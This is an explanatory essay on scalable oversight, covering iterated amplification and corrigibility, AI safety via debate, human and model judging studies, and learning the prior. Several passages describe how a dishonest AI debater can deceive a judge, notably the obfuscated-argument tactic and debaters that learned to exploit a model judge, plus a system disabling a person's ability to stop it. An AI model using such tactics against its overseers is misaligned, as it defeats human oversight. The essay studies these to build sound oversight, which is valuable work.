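Dividing a task must also preserve some knowledge of what to avoid. Christiano warned against asking which behaviour is best according to the user's values. When questioned, he suggested asking instead what the system should do given its best guess about those values. Unlike the first wording, which treats the guess as final, this leaves room to find out more and to reject a plan that includes removing a person's ability to stop the system. Similarly, the group should not ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast without also considering the drawbacks of each way.

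He admitted he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He also expected that being careful at every step would require a larger group to reach the same performance, although he hoped the trained model would have little of this overhead. Wei Dai and Saunders had misunderstood his original warning, and Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had too. All of them could read the whole text, so showing people everything does not guarantee that they will understand it.

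### "Human transistors"

Saunders was hopeful mainly because people can prepare for the role of low-bandwidth overseer without a time limit, even though they see little and have little time to think about each query. Researchers could teach the overseers about AI safety, write a manual on how requests go wrong when a group divides them, and spend a long time trying to trick them. He suggested asking whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could train someone, working with many assistants, to find an ambiguity.

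Wei Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably detects errors in its own model. The overseers cannot use their natural feel for people, so they would have to be trained to follow instructions mechanically, as "human transistors". If researchers can write such instructions, they could presumably give them to a computer instead.

Christiano gave two replies. The first, which he thought was more important, was that people might be able to write an algorithm that works but is far too slow to use, perhaps taking exponentially longer as the problem grows. Amplification, followed by training a fast model on the results, could make it competitive. The second was that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than anything a programmer could write by hand.

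Wei Dai pointed out that if the reply about speed is right, no human overseer is needed. The algorithm could take the person's place, and some other method might approximate it just as well. Christiano agreed that any other method would do if it could compete with ordinary training, but he knew of none. This is the explicit-core case, to which he assigned 50%. In that case, the "human transistors" objection is an accurate description of the scheme but doesn't refute it. The hard part becomes writing down the algorithm, and people's tacit knowledge helps only to the extent that they made it explicit beforehand.

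The reply about expressive power matters more for the messy core. Saunders gave the example of an overseer who sees one word of a sentence, with the rest hidden behind pointers. The overseer lists the word's possible meanings and sends out a new query for each. Someone who knows the language needs little preparation for this, while a program needs a dictionary. Wei Dai answered that dictionaries exist and are easy to make. Christiano said that the same method would work with grammatical phrases of up to ten words, and no dictionary covers all of those. A person's sense of the language would then help, but only because the permitted pieces had become larger, which also gives an attacker more ways to attack.

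Christiano conceded that reliably detecting ambiguities and errors is "out of reach for a small core of reasoning". He hoped for a core that avoids the wrong kind of optimisation from the start and gets better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity as the group grows. He was not optimistic about finding one that was already good at both.

This made Wei Dai realise that he and Christiano had been using "corrigible" differently. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* describes systems that help him to "make better decisions and clarify my preferences", among other things. Wei Dai had thought this required nearly human skill at understanding a user. Christiano explained that he had meant a system that helps as well as it can, with no minimum level of skill. Wei Dai added a note to the top of his post saying that he used the word slightly differently from Christiano.

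Christiano still called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess about how amplification could work. On his definition, a system that misreads requests through lack of skill can still be corrigible, so the title of Wei Dai's post is too strong. But the system would still be less capable, and Wei Dai asked whether one built from impoverished overseers would learn enough about helping people to attract any users. A competitive method has to learn that much, however corrigibility is defined.

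### Translating one sentence in pieces

Wei Dai asked how a group could match the best machine translator. The only way he could see was for the overseer to act as a "human neuron", imitating the translation software step by step and ignoring any knowledge of either language. Christiano thought the group could instead turn the source text into an explicit description of its meaning, and then turn that description into the target language. To find the meaning of a phrase, copies would ask whether it was an idiom, whether it was formed from its parts by a rule of grammar, and how writers had used similar phrases found in a large database.

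Wei Dai chose the test sentence "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ..." for its subtle ambiguity. In Christiano's procedure, the group tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks for the likely meanings of both halves and how plausible each meaning is. It then asks what each pair of meanings would mean together. Cutting after "class" gives the ordinary reading, in which some of the undisciplined children could not sit still and others perhaps could.

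The sentence might also mean that the undisciplined children in general could not sit still. Christiano said the group would have to go "a lot deeper" to find this reading. He was not sure it could do so without searching a very large database for similar usage, or systematically considering nearby meanings that the writer might have confused with this one. The example is hard, since many people reading the whole sentence would miss the second meaning too. But it shows that, under the restriction, somebody has to plan a long search to find a problem that a reader of the whole sentence might occasionally notice at once.

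Christiano did not write out the full procedure because it grows exponentially. A 20-word sentence has 19 places for the first cut and about 1.8 billion ways to be cut down to single words. It contains only 210 stretches of consecutive words, so a group that stored and reused its answers could avoid most of the repetition. But each stretch may have several meanings, and judging how plausible each meaning is starts another set of questions.

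The size of the group's procedure matters little in itself, because the trained model only has to imitate the answers. Christiano's condition is that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the original task. Wei Dai thought translation might fail this condition. Machines in 2018 could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could learn to apply linguistics well enough to reproduce that skill. Language models can now explain grammar and discuss ambiguous sentences, so the example is weaker, but the condition still applies to every task that a group divides.

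Wei Dai offered a second case, in which a system has to predict a property of a molecule. A group that divided the task in an obvious way would need to simulate quantum mechanics, or even discover it, and either would be much harder to learn than predicting the property. Christiano replied that the group should instead find whatever structure lets an ordinary trained system make the prediction. Sometimes this will be an opaque rule that happens to work, and developers will then need a separate argument that the rule is safe.

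Tacit knowledge also helps people find mistakes. When translation software produces a bad sentence, a programmer can look at the intermediate results and sense which one is wrong. Impoverished overseers lack that sense, and Wei Dai saw no way for a group of them to find the faulty step in an exponentially large procedure. Saunders suggested starting from the correct answer and working backwards, asking at each step how the answers below it should have been different. He thought one such pass would take about as much work as running the procedure once, although several passes might be needed. Christiano instead wanted to add each failure to a store of experience and rely on the mechanism that makes decisions from it, though he was not exactly sure what that mechanism should look like.

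### What nobody has measured

By the end of the exchange, both men accepted that dividing a task loses tacit knowledge and that a group starting from small queries will be poor at noticing ambiguity. They still disagree, mostly about how quickly the group improves and whether it improves evenly.

Saunders explained that evenness matters because a weak understanding of users leads to disaster only if the system is much better at acting in the world than at recognising what its users would object to. He thought it somewhat likely that a system would understand corrigibility before it could cause bad outcomes on purpose. But he said some narrow abilities could be dangerous without bringing any such understanding, so overseers would have to avoid training those first.

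The commenter zhukeepa thought uneven ability was normal. For example, someone might try to help a very awkward friend who reads clever replies from slips of paper on a date. Telling him to stop using the slips is easy, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong with them in a way that also keeps him from making the next mistake of the same kind. Zhukeepa expected an AI to have this difficulty with human judgment in general, and thought some of its well-meant mistakes would be catastrophic.

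Christiano accepted that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but denied that an AI must share it to be safe. He argued that although it takes great sophistication to know which binding agreements are good, it takes very little to notice that an agreement limiting everything one does in future is a serious step, and to check with the user first. He thought the commenter was imagining a system that was very clever in some ways and implausibly stupid in others. Wei Dai did not find this implausible, because dividing tasks might work much better in some areas than in others, and nobody yet knew which.

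Christiano's case does require the system to have some minimum abilities. If it can devise a profitable plan that involves killing someone, it must also be able to notice the killing and understand that it is bad, or at least risky enough to ask about. He thought experiments could probably check some of these assumptions, and that the assumptions would be false in some situations. He also acknowledged that even if the scheme succeeded, dangerous misunderstandings might be more common and moral progress might lag behind other kinds of progress.

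Both men wanted experiments, but Wei Dai suspected that clear results on understanding users would need far more amplification than a project like Ought's could provide. Another commenter proposed a smaller test, in which a malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions and a group without context would have to catch them all. The reply was "No plans currently, but it would be interesting."

Wei Dai still includes corrigibility and iterated amplification among the difficulties he has tried to make clear to other people, which he listed in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025). In the discussion of that list, he wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". Christiano's recent statements are about alignment in general. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) cites the "continued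 difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. According to Patel's summary two months later, Christiano believes that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

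## Recovering lost ability by having two sides argue over details

A group whose members each see a small piece of a task may miss something important because nobody knows which piece to examine. Debate is a way to find that piece. Two AI systems that can see the whole task defend rival answers, and each tries to point the judge to the detail that would refute the other's answer. The judge follows the dispute until it narrows to one small fact, and checks only that fact.

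In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then chooses the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the systems by having copies of a model play this zero-sum game against each other. After training, users can skip the debate and use only the opening answer. The method puts no limits on the model's internal design, so Irving and colleagues hoped it would be competitive.

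The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best strategy is to answer truthfully, because a false answer leaves the opponent a winning reply. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a particular setting.

### From "it's a cat" to a single pixel

Christiano tried the idea on pictures, in a game that Saunders quotes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Two debaters see a picture and the judge does not. Suppose the picture shows a cat and one debater has to claim it shows a dog. The honest debater says it is a cat because its ears are pointed, and the liar says the ears are round. The honest debater then says that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at about 60 degrees. To stay consistent, the liar has to say that the edge curves. A straight edge and a curved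 edge put fur in different places, so the debaters must disagree about whether a particular pixel is dark or light. The judge looks at that pixel, finds that it is dark, as the honest debater said, and decides for the cat.

Irving and colleagues built a website for a similar game, in which debaters can also draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture. Each debater may reveal only one pixel in the whole game, but can also state the colour of any other. If the statement is false, the opponent can win by revealing that pixel, so an opponent who declines to do so in effect admits that it is true. After some informal games, they reported that it was extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play. They left formal tests for later.

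After playing three rounds of his game, Christiano thought the honest debater could win "quite easily", and that this "pretty strongly suggests" that a low-bandwidth group could classify the picture. He reasoned that the debate reveals a tree of claims, with "it's a cat" at the top and single pixels at the bottom. If each claim rests on four simpler ones and there are five levels below the top, the tree ends in 1,024 claims about pixels. A debate follows one branch down to one pixel, while a group can work upwards from all 1,024 without any copy of the overseer having to see the whole picture. Some copies each look at a pixel, and others combine a few answers into a claim about an edge, then an ear, then an animal.

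The game is weaker evidence for the group than for debate. The honest debater can see the cat and knows where its ear is, whereas the group has to find the ear, perhaps by testing every position and size. Wei Dai's objection about translation also applies, because the tree exists only if somebody can say what distinguishes the two answers. Most people can say how cats differ from dogs, but they can tell two similar-looking acquaintances apart without being able to say how.

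### How a short debate can settle a long question

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how much work a debate can save the judge. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below about a trillion. She also states how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After 40 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime.

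In complexity theory, a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of work can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a proposed answer without a debate can settle only the problems in the class NP, which researchers believe is much smaller.

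*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most log *s* + 3 bits of a debate about a computation that uses *s* elementary logic operations. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 33 bits for a billion. Christiano's lower limit for an overseer is 10⁸ possible queries, or about 27 bits. In principle, an overseer restricted almost to that level could supervise very large computations.

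These results treat the judge as a fixed procedure that always answers a small question correctly. A person who judges a debate in ordinary language also hears the arguments, and both debaters are trained to win that person over. Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose a misleading argument, which protects the judge less than never seeing it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a training experiment from the same year in which debate made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the model that judged them.

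### Recognising digits from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment without language, using MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to name a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. The two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could choose pixels that gave a false impression.

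| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate in which the liar may change the lie | Debate in which the liar must name the lie first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Similar networks that see the whole digit usually get about 99% right. On that basis, debate with a fixed lie recovered roughly three-quarters of the accuracy the judge lost by seeing only a few pixels. The test was hard on the honest side, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded.

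Making the liar name the false digit first had a large effect, because a liar who may wait can respond to each honest pixel by switching to whichever wrong digit still fits. Once the lie is fixed, there are fewer possibilities to rule out, and a few pixels are enough. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. Debaters therefore could not point to a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, which is the easiest way to show that a digit is not an 8.

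The debaters here were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and could check exactly how the judge would react to each one. The experiment therefore shows what near-perfect play can do with a known judge, but not whether training would produce such play.

Even this judge saw more than Christiano's lower limit of 10⁸ possible inputs allows. Each revealed pixel has a shade and a position on a grid of 784 squares, so four pixels can form roughly 10²⁰ inputs and six can form roughly 10²⁹, close to his upper figure of 10³⁰. A judge held to the lower limit could see either the position and shade of one pixel or the positions of three pixels without their shades.

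### Judging a text without reading it

Most experiments with human judges have used long texts. The debaters know the text, and the judge may read little or none of it. Irving and colleagues had recommended this kind of design because researchers cannot easily find debaters who think better than the judge, but they can give debaters information the judge lacks.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers read passages of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, they wrote a short argument for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and picked up to three quotations to support it. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the passage. With only the passage, their accuracy was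 between 63% and 70%, depending on the type of question. It rose to between 72% and 74% when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no further improvement, with accuracy between 68% and 72%.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so nobody had answered the false ones. The same group therefore ran a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), in which ten writers added rebuttals. The judges were the best 16 of 32 candidates and had up to five minutes for each decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% once they had read the rebuttals too. When the researchers changed the payments to discourage guessing, judges abstained more often and gave wrong answers about 13% of the time with or without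 arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

Neither study let the debaters narrow a disagreement down to one fact, and the image game depends on that step. The judges could also search the passage themselves, so reading the arguments left them less time for a source they could trust.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the passage, only the arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer that is correct half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy,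 against 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, against 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy. The opposite can happen with a single adviser. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

| Study | Judges' access to the text | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
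|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds, plus quotations | 72–74% | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to five minutes, plus quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | 60% (no help) | 88% |

All four studies used questions from a set called QuALITY. Its creators found that people who read the whole text answered 93.5% correctly. On these figures, Khan's judges made up most of the difference between knowing nothing about a text and having read it, though the comparison is rough because the readers chose from four options and the judges from two. The judges' success depended on quotations they could trust, just as the digit experiment depended on pixels being shown accurately.

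Debate helps less when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on many kinds of task. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues then tested 507 people, across five conditions, on questions of this kind about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). By design, about half the judges in each condition started with a false general belief about the subject. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of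 a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The rise after debate was statistically significant, but it started from below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages correspond to 92 judges, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The judges had some sense of when they were right. Among those in the debate and group conditions who reported at least 75% confidence after the debate, 74% had chosen correctly. Combining several judges' votes also helped, and the best voting method raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The study had no comparison group equivalent to readers of the full text, so it cannot show how much of an expert's ability debate recovered.

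Model judges in the same study gave mixed results. When the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results matter for cost because models would have to judge most of the training debates.

### Obfuscated arguments

Perfect debaters can always find the false step in an argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them. To prevent evasion, for example, they made debaters state explicit claims and objections. To stop debaters from changing what they meant by a word,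 they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

The researchers could not stop one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument for a false conclusion out of steps that all look plausible. Both sides know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which.

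Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody has published them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to find a factor to say which. If the debaters keep dividing the range, each piece becomes less likely to contain the flaw, and the judge will almost certainly end up checking a true statement.

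The tactic works without a famous hard problem. To defend a false statement F, a debater can pick a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". One of these must be false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each claim again. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. A judge checking claims at random would have to check about 970 to have a 95% chance of finding the false one.

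The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of the physics problems and reached about 30 steps before expanding half of the argument. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. A dishonest debater can therefore claim that a sound argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge cannot easily tell this from the same claim made honestly. In the RSA case, the honest debater might persuade the judge that testing for factors is much easier than finding them, but the researchers saw no similar distinguishing feature in the physics cases.

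Tacit knowledge is part of the reason. Experienced physicists may rightly feel that one way of setting up a problem is clean and another will cause trouble. To convince a layperson, they have to replace that feeling with a long chain of explicit steps, and their experience may not help them find a mistake in somebody else's chain. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. The image game avoids this problem because both debaters can see the picture, so the honest one knows at every level which claim is false.

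They concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because a false conclusion would need many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of this kind. Amplification has the same weakness, because a group may divide a task into questions that the model cannot answer, and nobody can distinguish this from a good division without working through the whole tree. The evidence comes from a limited set of physics problems. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done this systematically.

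One remedy is to make each debater write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. Any flaw then appears in the text, but the amount of writing grows with the size of the full argument, which eliminates the saving that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues try to keep the debate short by changing what the honest opponent, Bob, has to do. He had to find the false step in the older game, but now he only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to show that he is wrong.

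1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states a probability for the answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller ones that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The rules compare what these new probabilities imply about the larger claim with the probability Bob gave before. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same number. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
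5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process on it.
6. In the last round a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities, and the rules compare it with his previous estimate.

Suppose Alice gives an obfuscated argument with ten steps, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each step a 90% chance of being true. He also says that exactly one is false, so the whole argument fails. Alice must then choose a step and say whether Bob's 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 when the step is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is zero, so Bob can defend himself without finding the false step.

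If Alice is honest and Bob is not, she has to be able to catch him. Suppose the original claim is true, but Bob gives it only a 20% chance. When Alice divides it into smaller claims, he can either give them high probabilities, which contradicts his first estimate and immediately loses him points, or understate some of them too. If he understates some, Alice keeps dividing the understated claims until a human judges one of them.

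Bob can spread one large lie over many small ones. If the conclusion needs all ten steps to be true, he can justify an error of 80 percentage points by being wrong by 8 points on each step. Alice would gain very little from exposing any one error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. If each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

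Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug show it works, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. To justify an error of 80 points on this claim, Bob has to be wrong by at least 20 points on some study. The points at stake are multiplied by ρ each round, which makes up for the smaller error (4 × 20 = 80), so Bob cannot reduce his loss by spreading a lie across many studies.

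Stability also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If each claim divides into ten smaller claims and there are five levels, random checking might take around 100,000 debates to catch one flaw. With ρ equal to 4, that number falls to around 1,000.

Besides stability, the guarantee requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim in her own honest argument and that the human judgments at the end are correct. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and the bound on how much more contains a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him using the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still be wrong on a particular question.

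One theorem gives how often Alice will be right if training succeeds. To guarantee that she is right more than 95% of the time with five levels and ρ equal to 4, the stability and answerable-claims conditions can each fail on only about two questions in a million. Real subjects may not come close to that, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so training might work even if the conditions fail more often. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the main theorem.

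If no stable argument is available, a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average, but an honest Alice loses as well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it also reduces ability, because the method rejects an answer that both debaters know is correct. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case, since one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check formal proofs and using debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. It is unknown how many practical questions have stable arguments.

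Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made the first attempt to train language models on this game. They used small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and questions from QuALITY, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The training barely worked. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. In a sample debate with a medium-sized model, the smaller claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% for all of them.

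Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the theory. They blame a structural mismatch between the incentives in the game and what models learn from them, but their experiment cannot rule out small models, shallow debates or noisy judging as the cause. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether a trained estimator can resist obfuscation.

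## Recovering lost ability from outside data and experts

Debate recovers an ability only if somebody can point to the small fact that settles the question. Christiano proposes a second remedy for skills that nobody can put into words. For example, if the overseers don't know French, the system treats the way French speakers write as a fact about the world, and learns it from records or by consulting people it does not fully trust.

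### Consulting a translator

Suppose a user wants an English letter translated into French. The overseers see too few words at a time to translate it well, so they might use outside help, such as a dictionary, a database of English sentences paired with French ones, or a professional translator. The translator reads the whole letter and sends back a French version. The overseers hold pointers to the two letters instead of reading them, and ask small questions, such as whether a second translator chose the same word for "you", or how often the database pairs a particular English phrase with a particular French one.

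The group then stores what it has learned. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano described stored facts as large trees of messages. A trained model works with a compressed version of a tree, and its supervisors can unpack the tree to check a particular part. He argued that such a store can hold as much as an ordinary model would have learned. Saunders gave the example of a system that breaks a vase because it does not know that vases are breakable. After receiving bad feedback, the group adds this fact to its database, then finds it the next time and handles vases more carefully.

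Christiano claims that this arrangement may isolate the security problem from training, although it does not remove the problem. In ordinary training, a translator's judgments directly shape the model, so a corrupted translator can produce a corrupted model. Here, a corrupted translator produces a bad translation, which overseers who have not read anything dangerous can compare with other evidence, give little weight or delete. But each time they consult such a source, they must still weigh what they might learn against the harm a false answer might do. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders counts learning to use these sources safely among the hard problems that designers must solve before they can use the low-bandwidth scheme at all.

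### Wei Dai's dilemma

A bad answer about French usually results in a clumsy letter. Wei Dai is more worried that the group would also have to use texts, recordings and conversations with people to learn how to understand requests and keep users in control. The group would then use this knowledge to divide later tasks better.

Suppose the group wants to know whether a user would object to a business plan. If it shows an outside adviser the whole plan and the user's history, the adviser can use their intuition about people. But a long text produced by a capable system might corrupt the adviser, and the group would then store a corrupted idea of what users want. If the group asks only whether one phrase in a message sounds annoyed, the adviser is safe but cannot tell whether the user would mind the plan. Consulting outside experts therefore involves the same tradeoff between large and small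 requests as using the scheme's own overseers.

Wei Dai also asks what the group contributes. In the early rounds, its members can do little except follow literal instructions, and the knowledge comes from outside. Developers could train an ordinary machine-learning model on the same data without this setup.

The best available reply to the dilemma builds on the isolation claim. Corrupting an adviser does less damage than corrupting an overseer, because the group can check one adviser against others who have not read the same material. The group can also use books and recordings made before the system existed, since the system could not have shaped their content, though the system still chooses which ones to use. The safety of a request also depends on more than its size. On Christiano's measure of complexity, a long letter from an ordinary correspondent may be safer than a short text that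 a capable system has picked from millions.

This reply works only if the group can recognise a corrupted adviser, which is hard when advisers exposed to the same bad argument will agree with each other. Christiano said the system is free to admit ignorance or hand a question to another process. Wei Dai answered that a group that improvises its way of learning about people has no theory for judging where its competence ends.

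Christiano said that what the group adds to ordinary machine learning is human understanding of how the system builds and uses its knowledge. People would supply the reasoning that makes its picture of the world accurate, even if that picture contained some unexplained regularities. Wei Dai then suggested a shortcut: the overseers could train ordinary models on outside data, inspect them with whatever tools they have, and use them in the next round. Christiano accepted that the scheme could end up looking like this, but said the group would probably still have to reproduce or check most of such a model's implicit reasoning to confirm that the model is safe.

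### Learning the prior

By 2020, knowledge of this kind had become the main focus of Christiano's theoretical work. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020), he imagines a language model trained on a great deal of English and Klingon text, but no translations between them. The model writes both languages fluently, but no person speaks both, so human raters cannot tell which of two translations is better. Debaters who disagree about whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success" cannot narrow the dispute to one decisive fact, because each of many phrases provides only a little evidence, and to interpret a phrase they would also have to agree on what its other words mean.

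Christiano proposes a solution called learning the prior, where a prior is how plausible someone finds a claim before seeing the evidence. Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. Developers have a set of examples, D, with known answers, and a set of new cases, D′, without answers. They would usually fit a model to D and hope that what it learns also holds for D′. Here, they instead look for a text of background knowledge, z, that would help a person to answer.

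1. People judge how plausible various texts are, and developers train a model to predict these judgments.
2. People take a text z as given, look at one case x, and judge how likely each answer y is. Developers train a second model to predict these judgments too.
3. A computer searches for the text with the highest score, given by the formula below. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge samples of them and developers retrain both models.
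4. People use the winning text to answer a sample of cases from D′, and developers train a final model to imitate them on the rest.

The score of a text is

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the text, P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone relying on it would give to the correct answer, and the sum covers every example in D. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time, so z can draw on far more data than a person could read. The final model only has to copy human answers to the kind of case it was trained on. People's judgment determines how the lessons of D carry over to D′.

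In Barnes's example, people who know dogs but not their breeds have to label photographs. Every husky in D is standing on snow, while some in D′ are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find that rule much less plausible than "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".

Suppose people give the wolf description a plausibility of 1 in 1,000 and the snow rule 1 in 1 million, and someone following either text assigns 95% probability to the right label on each of 100 photographs. In natural logarithms, the photographs add −5.1 to both scores. The wolf description scores −6.9 − 5.1 = −12.0 and the snow rule scores −13.8 − 5.1 = −18.9, so the search keeps the wolf description.

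However, the handicap for being implausible is fixed, while the examples count for more as their number grows. If the wolf description gave the right label a probability of only 90%, it would still win with 100 photographs (−17.4 against −18.9) but lose with 200 (−28.0 against −24.1). People's good sense therefore protects best against a bad rule that fits the data no better than the right one.

For Klingon, a helper model that explains phrases replaces z. A person uses its explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text, and developers adjust the helper until the guesses improve. The person then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations. The helper has to answer questions about meaning because a dictionary would not be enough, just as someone with only a Spanish dictionary translates Spanish poorly.

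One reader asked what would keep the helper honest. If the next word in a list of fruit is "pineapple", the helper could reveal it, or could pretend that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either would improve the guess. Only people's judgment of how plausible a helper is counts against such tricks. Christiano thought a crude version of that judgment might be enough for translation, but he called the general proposal a "vague hope".

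### Where the search breaks down

People can easily judge a few sentences about huskies, but a text z containing everything a large network knows might run to trillions of words. Another model would have to produce passages of z on request, and people would need amplification or debate to find and check the relevant ones. Learning the prior then depends on the same methods whose gaps it was supposed to fill. Christiano later came to expect that z would have to be about as large as the network itself and look much like its internal weights. *Notes on learning the prior* also treats how to represent this background knowledge as the central issue.

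Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person trying to label the dog photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain how to find edges pixel by pixel. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with labelled parts, such as a unit marked as detecting dogs' ears. People could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works. But the labels might be false, since calling a snow detector a husky detector fits the photographs in D equally well. To catch this mistake, people would have to notice that the ears, tail and coat made no difference to the result.

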